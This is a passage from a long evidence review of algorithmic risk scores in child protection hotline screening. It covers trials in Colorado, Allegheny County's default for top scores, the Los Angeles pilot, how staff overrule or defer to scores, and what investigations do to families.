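Neither research team compared Allegheny's screening with that of a county that had no score. Allegheny's abuse reports can't serve as the comparison, because the county investigates all of them. Pennsylvania counties without a tool would work better, since the 2015 change in state law affected them too. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Allegheny's screeners would have kept closing more reports, as screeners nationally have done since 2017, or whether the racial gap would have kept narrowing, if the county had not adopted the score.

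The tool's effects are also hard to separate from those of other reforms. Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the launch's timing was unrelated to any other change in screening. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that came with it, including a lower age limit for mandatory field screens and a larger role for call screeners in recommending decisions. They suspect that, for children aged four to six, a full investigation sometimes replaced the home visit that the old rule had required.

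Even an exact count of the extra investigations would not show whether they did any good. Among investigated children in the high-risk group, 31.5 percent were reported again within 180 days in 2019–20, almost the same as the 31.1 percent before scoring. The share investigated again rose from 21.5 to 28.2 percent, as expected when the same default applies to the next call. Among high scorers first reported for abuse, that share rose less, from 24.1 to 28.1 percent, so some of the increase probably had other causes.

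A better test is to compare families on either side of the cut-off. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) did this in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* and found that children just above the cut-off had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the two months after the report. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail.

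## What did a trial in Colorado and a pilot in Los Angeles find?

Nobody can observe what would have happened in Allegheny without the tool, but a randomised trial provides a comparison because chance decides which families' scores staff see. Grimon and Mills ran one in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Staff investigated about as many families when they could see scores as when they could not, and seeing scores did not lead them to investigate high-scoring families more often. Even so, children whose scores were visible later made fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment.

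Los Angeles County uses a score later in the process, to pick out open investigations that supervisors should watch more closely. It reports fewer deaths and near-deaths among the families it flags, but its latest account of the pilot gives no figure for removals.

### How the Colorado trial worked

In this county, three or four teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes, and the team discusses each report until everyone agrees. Teams investigate about 30 percent of reports, well below the national share.

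The model resembles Allegheny's, but it relies mostly on past child protection records and leaves out the new allegation. Teams read the caller's account, opened the tool and then discussed the report. The tool showed scores only for randomly chosen families, with one for each child and the highest displayed most prominently. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

Managers encouraged staff to use the tool but did not require it, and the training warned against deciding by the score alone. A child with no history might score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires staff to investigate. A long history might produce a high score even when the new complaint does not meet the legal definition of maltreatment. Teams recorded the score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one.

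Grimon and Mills then linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records. They counted visits starting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

### Fewer hospital visits from the same number of investigations

The table shows the six kinds of visit that the researchers had chosen before the trial as signs of possible maltreatment.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score shown | Change when staff could see the score | p-value |
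|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency that better care might have prevented | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value for injuries, 0.068 before rounding, means that if scores made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred. Researchers usually want five or fewer. None of the six results meets that standard alone, but all six moved in the same direction. Grimon and Mills also put the outcomes on a common scale and averaged them into one harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). This reduction is about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster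 care during the trial and those who did not.

A small number of children may account for much of the fall in the index. The share of children in the worst one percent was 1.5 percent without scores and about 0.6 percent with them, a difference of roughly 20 children. Children in that group were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations across some 2,300 children totals about 117, and 20 children at six each would account for all of it. A screening tool ought to help the worst-off children most, but a result that depends on so few of them could easily have come out differently.

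Two checks support the finding. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, the score was temporarily unavailable when staff tried to see it, and these children did no better than the control group. The total number of hospital visits did not change significantly, so parents do not seem to have been avoiding doctors.

The trial was too small to show whether scores lead to more removals, with only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change. New reports fell by 5 percent, which could be due to chance.

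### Better choices without more visits to high scorers

The critics' argument depends mostly on which families the teams chose to investigate. Without scores, teams in this county investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at much the same rate, and that changed little when they could see the scores. Critics expect a long file to produce a high score and the high score to lead to a visit, but the second step did not happen here.

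Yet the teams that saw scores made better choices about which reports to close. Families were randomly assigned, so the children in both groups should have faced about the same danger overall. If the children whose reports one group's teams closed later went to hospital less often, those teams must have closed the reports of safer children. Among children whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when staff had seen a score. If the scores had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance between five and ten times in a hundred.

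Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The investigators themselves did not normally know the score. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without scores tended to investigate those with fewer recent hospital visits of the six kinds and to close the reports of those with more. That tendency disappeared when teams had scores, though they could not see medical records in either case.

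Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams could then judge which families would benefit from a visit, which the model does not estimate. For example, a team can distinguish between two children with the same score when one caller is repeating last spring's complaint and the other is reporting that a violent father has just moved back in.

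The discussion notes fit this account. When scores were available, teams were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Almost all the reduction in harm came in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

These shifts in wording are small, and the explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers did not test a plain summary of the records without a score, so they could not rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well as a number from 1 to 20.

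### Would obeying the score have worked better?

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, because state law sets its own conditions for an investigation. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of control-group children with the highest scores.

For children who were investigated but would not have been under the score alone, the researchers assumed that closing the report would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children whom the score would have added, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation. Under realistic values, teams using the score still did better than the score alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The estimate is good evidence that automation would not have brought large gains, but only weak evidence that it would have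 done worse.

The equity estimate is less ambiguous. The score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff chose without it, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those children. This is close to what critics say happens when nobody overrules a score.

The researchers also asked whether the county should have been required to investigate every child with the top score of 20. Among top-scoring children whose reports were closed by control teams, which could not see the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Among those whose reports were closed by teams that could see it, later harm was only 0.1 above. Mandatory investigation might therefore have helped families when staff could not see the score, but would mostly have added investigations when they could.

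This matters for Allegheny, which introduced its default for top scores at the same time as the scores and then investigated far more of the highest-scoring children. The Colorado results support showing staff a score, but they don't support the default. The comparison of families on either side of Allegheny's cut-off does support it, because it found fewer injuries among children just above the cut-off, so the value of a default is still in dispute.

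### How much weight the trial can bear

Grimon and Mills preregistered the six kinds of visit but not the combined index, which is the only overall measure of harm that is statistically significant at the usual threshold. They tried several other ways of combining the visits and got similar results, with p-values as high as 0.100.

The finding about Black children is based on 170 of them. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. With scores visible, the two rates were about the same. The researchers say each group they compared here had at least 23 children. In a group of 23, one different decision changes the rate by more than four points. The 60-point gap is too large to dismiss, but its true size could be very different. The researchers saw no extra harm among the low-scoring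 Black children, though they would have struggled to detect it.

The evidence that scores narrowed differences in harm between groups of children is also weak. In the control group, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children. With scores, the estimated gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported the reductions as highly significant, but the researchers later found that they had misapplied a command in their statistics program.

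The researchers also withdrew a smaller claim, made in an earlier draft, that teams with scores became slightly less inclined to investigate children with high scores. The pattern disappeared when they left out 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where staff did not use the tool. To their credit, they explain both corrections, but the corrections show how much the secondary results depend on details of the analysis.

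About a third of the randomised children are missing from the final sample. Some had a sibling already in the trial, some were in reports that never reached an ordinary team, and others had their assignment overwritten by a programming error. The two remaining groups were similar on everything the researchers checked.

The county is also unusual, with a population that is 92 percent white and a median income about 15 percent above the national average. The trial belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who designed the Allegheny tool. Vaithianathan's centre built the tool used in the trial, so measuring harm from hospital records is a good safeguard.

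Effects on staff may also wear off. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares morning and afternoon decisions from 2020 to 2023 in a large western county where, because of a technical fault, staff could see scores only in morning meetings. With scores, staff investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more families to the softer assessment track, while decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and faded with time.

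### Why a trial in Douglas County settled less

Douglas County, also in Colorado, tested a similar tool earlier, in a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019 (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *Douglas County Decision Aid*). The centre, which built the tool, had scored old reports from the county and found that staff had closed many with the highest scores and investigated many with the lowest (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020).

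Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who were not involved in building the tool, evaluated that trial. They assigned the tool to teams meeting on particular days, so a family could fall into a different group each time somebody reported it. If half the meetings had the tool, a family reported three times would have a seven in eight chance of having the tool used at least once. The two groups would therefore end up with similar experiences, and any difference in their children's injuries would be hard to detect. The pandemic also disrupted the work. Grimon and Mills, who designed their own trial to keep families from switching groups, describe the Douglas study as too small to detect effects on children.

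The effects on staff were modest. Discussions became slightly shorter. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that staff with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Critics worry about this kind of increase in investigations among high scorers, though here it was small.

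The point at which teams saw the score may help explain why the two trials differ. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after they had discussed a report and reached a view. In the later trial, teams looked at the score before their discussion. A score seen at the end can only confirm or challenge a decision, and Eiermann and colleagues found just two changed decisions in transcripts covering 207 reports. Both times, a high score led a team that had planned to close a report to look further. Nobody has directly tested whether the order matters, and the two counties differed in other ways.

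### Closer supervision in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles model scores only reports that the hotline has already sent for investigation. It uses 292 items from the county's own child protection records, including the new allegation, to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years. If a report scores in the top tenth and involves a child aged ten or younger, the model flags it for "enhanced support". Supervisors are then meant to watch the investigation more closely and make sure the family gets services. Three of the county's regional offices began using the model in August 2021.

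In Los Angeles, unlike in Allegheny, the investigator knows about the flag. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, who designed the model, explain in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (2021) that everyone working on the case can see the flag, though as a label without a number. Staff in the pilot offices also received a short summary of the family's history for every open investigation, flagged or not, so the flag was only part of what changed.

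In tests on past reports, 56.9 percent of children whose scores were in the top tenth entered foster care within two years, against 13.8 percent of all investigated children. The model's AUC was 0.83, higher than Allegheny's. The designers also looked at 19 children aged ten or younger who died by homicide. The model would have flagged 10 of the 19 in an investigation before their death, against about 10 percent of children who did not die. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the flag reflects danger to children as well as how courts tend to decide. The model also flags Black families more often, because Black children enter foster care more often.

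*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* gives the county's main result in a July 2026 addendum (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026). In the months after a high-risk investigation, the rate of deaths and near-deaths was 23 percent lower in pilot offices, where these investigations were flagged, than in other offices. The designers call the difference statistically significant. Staff in the pilot offices also contacted flagged families more often, and investigators consulted more people who knew them.

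Comparing families whom the model rated equally risky is sensible, but the county chose the offices partly by location and partly by which other pilots they were already running, not at random. The addendum gives no counts and does not state whether the offices' death rates were already lower before August 2021.

The counts matter because deaths and near-deaths are rare. By a rough calculation, a fall of 23 percent would stand out from chance only if about 70 would have occurred in the pilot offices without the pilot. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) gives August 2021 to December 2023 as the period of the county's analysis. The county carried out some 42,000 investigations in 2023, so if the three pilot offices were of average size among its 20, they would have handled about 15,000 over that period. Around 1,500 of those would have been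 flagged, and 70 deaths and near-deaths would mean nearly one for every twenty flagged investigations, which seems too many. The designers may have used a longer period or a more precise method, but nobody outside can check the figure without the counts.

### The missing figure for removals

Closer supervision could prevent a death by getting a family help sooner or by taking the child away. The difference matters to critics of over-intervention, but the addendum does not report how many flagged children entered foster care. The 2024 release from Los Angeles County DCFS says only that there were no "race-based increases" in placements and no increase in racial disparities. Both could be true even if removals had risen equally for every race.

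Without that figure, another of the county's results is hard to interpret. The addendum suggests that new reports became less common among flagged children who stayed at home. If the offices had removed more of the children in greatest danger, those left at home would have been safer to begin with, and reports about them would have fallen even if the extra supervision did nothing.

In a randomised trial in Northampton County, supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score along with the usual records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 children's reports over 14 months. Seeing the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities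 widened.

This fits both the defenders' claim of better targeting and the critics' prediction of more intrusion. The fall in later reports does not settle which is right, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. Hospital records like those in the Colorado trial would be a better test.

Studies that compare agencies have found less encouraging results for models used on open investigations. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study of 121 counties that found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Gaps between racial groups narrowed, but the agencies may have intervened more in poorer families.

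### Using low scores to close investigations

The Los Angeles pilot also aimed to find unnecessary investigations that fall disproportionately on Black families, according to Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022). Staff reviewed 40 reports about Black children that the hotline had sent for investigation although the model scored them in the lower half, and that had ended with no finding and no open case. The reviewers concluded that the hotline had been right to send them on, because many involved domestic violence and the families needed follow-up. The reviewers were judging their own agency's decisions, but their conclusion also suggests that a report with a low score can still be serious.

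In July 2025 three offices started a second review of low-scoring reports before anyone visits the family. To qualify, a report must score in the lower half and allow five days for a response. It must not allege physical abuse, sexual abuse or severe neglect, and the family must have no open case. Staff read the caller's account, may phone people who know the family, and can close the report or refer the family to a local service.

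Between mid-July and mid-December 2025, the model marked 378 of the 2,005 investigations in those offices for this review, or 19 percent. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues do not report how many of the 378 investigations the staff closed. Staff in all three offices said that the model sometimes marked a neglect report, usually because the family had little history on file, even though the report's details plainly called for a visit. The alert arrives the day after the report, when an investigator may already have contacted the family. The county planned to track the decisions for three months from May 2026, along with any later reports about the same children, before extending the review to other offices.

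## Do child protection workers follow the score?

Staff in Allegheny County and Colorado often overrule risk scores, mostly ignore middling ones and seldom change a decision because of a score. They follow high scores much more when a default rule applies and managers review the exceptions.

Critics fear that busy screeners will defer to the score, which researchers call automation bias. They also fear that a screener who doubts a high score will be afraid to close the report in case the child later dies. Defenders answer that a person always makes the decision, and Allegheny County's leaders say that their tool never decides alone. In a 2022 Associated Press report, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, advocates worry that agencies might use similar tools with little or no human involvement.

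### When the screen showed the wrong score

A technical fault allowed researchers to test whether screeners deferred to the score. In the first seventeen months of scoring, Allegheny's system sometimes entered zeros where a family had records, so screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared screeners' decisions with both the correct and the displayed scores.

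Screeners treated families with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following it. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent to investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30 percent when it was not. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others. Some reports should have carried a flag that makes investigation the default. Screeners sent these to investigation about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

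This is good evidence that a wrongly low score did not lead screeners to close reports. The evidence that they resisted wrongly high scores, which worry critics of over-intervention, is weaker. Screeners sent 66 percent of all flagged reports for investigation, and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They were more sceptical of the mistaken flags, but still sent investigators to most of the families involved. Many of those families probably had correct scores just below the cut-off and might have had a visit anyway, so these figures don't show how many extra visits the fault caused. Below the highest scores, screeners did not clearly discount numbers that were too high.

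The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from complete data. The study shows that screeners' decisions fitted the corrected scores better than the displayed ones, but this doesn't mean the decisions were right about the children.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners could spot the errors because they still had the family's records in front of them and had learned the job without a score. Fewer screeners have that experience as staff leave. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine Allegheny call screeners in July 2021, four of whom had never done the job without the tool. Another study of the county's hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked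 there before the county introduced it.

Following the score more closely does not necessarily lead to more investigations, though. The senior screeners were also far more likely to refer a report for investigation, even after the researchers controlled for the score and other features of the case. An office that lost its senior screeners might therefore overrule the score less often and still investigate fewer families.

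### What strict obedience would have done

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated what would have happened if nobody had overruled the score. They compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a rule that investigated every neglect report scoring 15 or more and closed the rest. The rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and White children, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

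Shortly before the researchers presented these results, the county told them that the data file they had used contained errors. It sent a new file with better markers for individual children and for families who already had open cases. The researchers reran all their analyses and published the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of children sent for investigation.

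| Who or what decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: rule at 15 or more | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: staff with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Corrected data: rule at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected data: staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
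| Corrected data: only flagged reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding, that the rule would have produced a wider racial gap than staff did, held after the correction. Cheng and colleagues had chosen a cutoff of 15 partly because the rule would then investigate about as many children as staff did, but in the corrected data it would have investigated about 59 percent of these children, while staff investigated about 47 percent. This difference doesn't explain the rule's wider racial gap, because a rule that investigated only the flagged reports would have reached far fewer children than staff did and still had a wider gap.

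The 17.9-point gap would arise only if the tool ran alone, which the county never intended. Defenders can fairly say the result suggests that human discretion works as they promised, but that doesn't make the score a remedy for the racial gap. The gap in staff decisions was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points with it, so on these figures staff mostly kept the score from widening it.

Haim and Vaithianathan found that, in the western county they studied, a policy based on the score alone would have predicted removals better than screeners' decisions did. They accept that a score that leaves out the new allegation does not by itself give an agency legal grounds to act, but they suggest that policymakers consider stronger recommendations based on it.

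The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as right if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close as right if neither happened. In the original data, the rule was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent. The researchers no longer believe their analysis shows which was more accurate. This would be hard to show with any data, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

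### Why screeners overrule the score, and why some give in

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed a sample of Allegheny staff that included four supervisors. When staff overruled a high score, it was mostly because of something they had learned on the phone. In one case the father's record seemed to have pushed the score up, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents kept reporting each other, and each call added to the family's file. One screener said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers.

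Staff knew little about the tool. The county had published the documentation but told its screeners little, so that they could not adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Screeners learned about the tool by guessing scores before running it, or by running it again with one relative left out. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. A screener who doesn't know why a score is high can't tell whether it reflects new information or an old record she has already discounted. Several screeners said they would pay more attention to the score if they understood it.

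The interviews also support the critics. Staff described monthly meetings at which the county's analysts discussed how often supervisors had overridden the high-risk protocol, and believed that in some months there had been too many overrides. One supervisor described helping screeners who wondered whether they had to send on a report that raised no safety concern, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Supervisors must also explain each override in writing, which the designers intended as a prompt to reflect. Staff found this tedious, and some said that when they used the explanation to question a score, they were told why the score was right.

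Staff believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had. The figures point the same way. Screeners sent on 66 percent of flagged reports in the first seventeen months. For 2019–20, the second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, published in 2023, put the share of children investigated under the default at 77 percent. The model and the method of counting had both changed, so this is only suggestive. (Cheng and colleagues put overrides at 21 percent of flagged children in the early period, but that figure comes from the original file, which overstated how many reports staff investigated.)

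Staff don't always describe the score's influence on them accurately. One screener told the researchers of never having changed a recommendation because of the score. But while the researchers watched, the same person saw a high score and switched a report from closing to investigation, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to make investigation the default. The researchers saw only 21 decisions made with the tool, so they can't say how common this is.

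Supervisors can also face pressure not to investigate. One closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators, who had complained about being sent on visits that seemed pointless. Investigators don't see the score, so the supervisor could not easily explain such visits to them.

Some staff welcomed the score. One screener gave it more weight when a caller complained of a dirty house, because they feared judging the family by their own standards. Supervisors used it when they were unsure. Another screener said they followed it more "if you're in a hurry", which is close to what critics mean by deference.

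### How Colorado teams explained away a score

In the Douglas County transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. Nobody questioned scores that matched the team's view. One caseworker said that a low score on a report they were closing "makes sense". Staff called scores in the middle of the scale "useless", and a caseworker who saw a 12 said, "I don't know what that means." Allegheny staff told Kawakami and colleagues much the same about scores of 10 to 14.

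When the score conflicted with their own judgment, teams looked for faults in the model. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to factors such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these explanations were sound, since the model did leave out the new allegation. Others were guesses. For instance, staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this model did not use them.

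Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant link, but the test was too imprecise to settle much. By a rough calculation from the published estimate, a report scoring 20 could still have had three times the odds of investigation of a report scoring 1. The tool was also new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, the transcripts are better evidence of what staff do with a score than interviews are, and they show little deference. If staff accept every score that agrees with them and explain away most of the rest, the tool will mainly make them more confident in decisions they have already made.

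### Why the default matters more than the number

A score that staff ignore neither increases investigations nor protects children. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this as a dilemma for agencies, because a tool tends to have little effect if staff may disregard it, and giving it more effect requires a rule to enforce it. In the county they studied, staff seemed to consult the score more over time even as its effect on their decisions faded. One remedy they suggest is to investigate high-scoring reports unless the team records its reasons for closing them. Allegheny already does this for its top scores.

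That rule gives the critics' fear its strongest support. In Allegheny, the share of children investigated rose by 21 percentage points where the default applied and hardly changed for other children with high scores. Haim and Vaithianathan found a smaller effect from labels alone. The tool they studied coloured each score from green to red, and they compared reports just either side of each boundary between colours, where the predicted risk was nearly the same. Staff investigated more when the label changed from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), but the other boundaries mostly made no difference, and at one of them the share investigated unexpectedly fell. Managers choose these boundaries and defaults, so an agency could change how many families it investigates without changing the model.

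Staff can use a score without obeying it. In the trial run by Grimon and Mills, teams that saw scores did not visit more high-scoring families than teams that didn't, but they seemed to choose better among them. The researchers also suggest that a low score may have prompted staff to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. That is a guess about what staff were thinking, but it illustrates how attention to a score can also prevent an investigation. The extra foster care placements in the Northampton trial run by Baron and colleagues suggest that staff sometimes act on the highest scores.

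### Fear of blame after a child's death

Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to investigate too much, because a missed danger can lead to a death, bad publicity and political pressure. This is plausible, but they did not test it. FREOPP writes that after a serious incident, people almost always ask next whether the agency had prior contact with the family. If the agency uses scores, they could also ask what the score was. A supervisor who had overridden a score of 19 would have to defend a written decision, but would probably never have to explain sending investigators to a safe family with the same score.

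The evidence for this kind of defensive screening is indirect. In the Douglas County transcripts, the two decisions that changed both moved towards investigation, and in another discussion staff worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a report "because of the score". Staff in the wider trial investigated slightly more high-risk reports when they could see scores, and Eiermann and colleagues suggest that fear of missing a child in danger may be the reason. In Allegheny, staff described pressure mainly from the county's own managers and analysts. A low score might have the opposite effect, since a screener who closes a report scoring 2 can cite the score if the decision goes wrong.

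No study seems to have examined how a publicised child death affects decisions at an agency that uses risk scores. Allegheny could do this with records it already reviews, by comparing how often supervisors closed reports scoring 18 to 20 and reports scoring 15 to 17 in the months before and after such a death. If closures fell only in the higher-scoring group, the default would be making staff more defensive. If they fell equally in both groups, staff would have become more cautious for reasons that had little to do with the default.

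## What does an investigation do to a family?

Most parents find an investigation frightening, and some trust their doctors, therapists and schools less afterwards. Yet in Allegheny County, children whose families were investigated because of a high score had fewer injuries while the investigation lasted. The evidence of fear comes mainly from interviews, and the evidence on injuries comes from one study of families with scores near the cut-off. Nobody seems to have measured both fear and injuries in the same families.

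The critics' argument depends on visits doing harm even when the investigator finds nothing, since most visits end that way. An investigation can also lead to an opened case, with months of monitoring, or to the child's removal. The evidence on the effects of visits, opened cases and removals differs in kind and quality.

### What an investigator looks at and writes down

One of the fullest descriptions of ordinary investigations is Kelley Fong's *Getting Eyes in the Home* (2020). Fong, a sociologist, spent two to three months in each of two Connecticut child protection offices. She followed 37 cases, sitting in on a home visit in each, and interviewed 27 of the mothers. She also interviewed 38 professionals who report families, including teachers, police officers and hospital staff.

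An investigation there takes 45 days and usually involves three home visits. The first may come without warning and often lasts an hour or more. The investigator looks around the home, including the children's bedrooms, and interviews parents and children individually. The questions cover income, drug use, mental health, discipline and violence between partners, and can extend to a parent's childhood traumas, whatever the caller alleged. The investigator also checks the household's criminal records and asks to speak to the school and the paediatrician. Fong describes these steps as common practice.

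Investigators also check children for injuries, as they did in the Colorado trial. Agencies don't seem to publish how often staff ask a child to undress, so it's hard to tell whether the strip-searches Wexler describes are routine or rare.

An investigation leaves a long record. Connecticut investigators typically write 5,000 to 10,000 words about a family, and the state keeps them for at least five years, or indefinitely if it substantiates the allegation. The next investigator reads the file before visiting. An earlier investigation also adds a point to the family's next risk assessment, whatever it found, and five points lead to a recommendation to open a case. The softer track, in which nobody rules on whether maltreatment occurred, can leave a record too. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) reports that Missouri uses this track for most families and can keep the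 record indefinitely.

Some families are also separated briefly in a way that would probably not count as a removal. *Pete Buttigieg’s Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations*, from the advocacy group Children's Rights, gives the example of the former US transportation secretary. A caseworker and police told him he could not be alone with his four-year-old twins until they had investigated an allegation, which proved unfounded. The twins spent the night with their grandparents and came home the next day.

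### Fear, and what some mothers found useful

The mothers Fong interviewed overwhelmingly described their first reaction as fear that the agency would take their children. In most of these cases, both the person who had reported the family and the investigator expected the children to stay at home. The mothers had no way of knowing that, and their fear had some basis, since nationally about one in twenty investigated children does not remain at home.

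One mother barely slept after the first visit and felt sick all night, going over what she had said. Two months later the agency had closed her case, and she was grateful to the investigator for suggesting a grief counsellor and finding a programme that helped pay for summer camp. But she still worried that if she had an accident in the street, somebody would bring up the old file. Some Black and Latina mothers were also afraid that the agency would take a White professional's word over theirs.

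Many of the mothers Fong interviewed in Connecticut ended up finding the investigation helpful, or at least harmless, which critics mention less often. The interviews don't support the sweeping claim, in webinar slides from the Institute for Research on Poverty (2024), that child protection oversight is "traumatic, stigmatizing, and punitive by nature". They do show that fear is an ordinary part of the process, even in cases that nobody involved thinks are serious.

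Fong's interviews can't show how many families suffer lasting harm. She gave preference to mothers who had not been investigated before, for whom the visit may have been more alarming, and her sample included no cases of critical injury. She met the mothers by arriving with the investigator, so they may have been guarded about how angry or frightened they were. The interviews describe the mothers' experience, so they are weak evidence about what the children felt. The study had no comparison group of similar families who were not visited.

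Investigators can offer families only limited help in return. The agency could refer parents to therapy, drug treatment or parenting support, pay for a few nights in a hotel, and hand out bus passes, furniture and strollers. It could rarely do anything lasting about housing, which was the main need in New Haven, one of the two areas. An investigator on her way to see a mother reported over poor housing asked, "What do they want us to do, get rid of the roaches?" She found the home safe and closed the case. For a family like that, the visit caused fear and created a record but did not provide better housing.

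### Families who stop confiding

A mother in New Haven, whom Fong calls Gaby, found one night that her 15-year-old daughter had slipped out. When the girl came back, Gaby hit her on the legs with a belt two or three times. She told her daughter's therapist the next day, and the therapist called the hotline, hoping the agency would explain what was acceptable and find the family more services. The investigator, who would not have made the call herself, thought Gaby was simply a worried parent. The investigator visited three times, looked into more intensive mental health care for the girl, and closed the case.

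Gaby came to like the investigator but stopped trusting the therapist. "How can someone help me if I don't tell them everything?" she asked. She had been close to the therapist but now declined to talk to her, though her daughter kept going to therapy.

One mother had been reported after testing positive for marijuana in pregnancy. After the birth she thought she might have postnatal depression, but she hid it from her midwife for fear of being judged a danger to the baby. If she was right about the depression, the report had made her child less safe. Mothers were generally most hurt when they had been close to the person who reported them, so reporting tended to damage the relationships most likely to help.

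Larger surveys fit this account but can't prove it. Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025), in *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, used a long-running American survey of families and found that mothers with recent child protection contact were more disengaged from formal institutions. A mother in crisis may lose touch with a clinic or school for the same reasons that led someone to report her, and statistical controls can only partly account for this.

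Fear of the agency also affects whether people report other families. Fong interviewed 74 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, and Georgia Tech's *Exploring Empathy in Mothers' Decisions to Call Child Protective Services* describes how they hesitated to call the agency even when they suspected child abuse or neglect. In New York City, where nearly half of Black children are investigated by age 18, parents quoted by Just Tech call child welfare "an unavoidable system". If a score leads to more visits in one neighbourhood, some of the harm may therefore fall on children there whom nobody reports.

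### Injuries just above and below Allegheny's cut-off

The best evidence on the effect of a visit comes from the 2025 study of children on either side of Allegheny's cut-off. One of its three authors came from the county's Department of Human Services, which is a reason to read its findings with some care.

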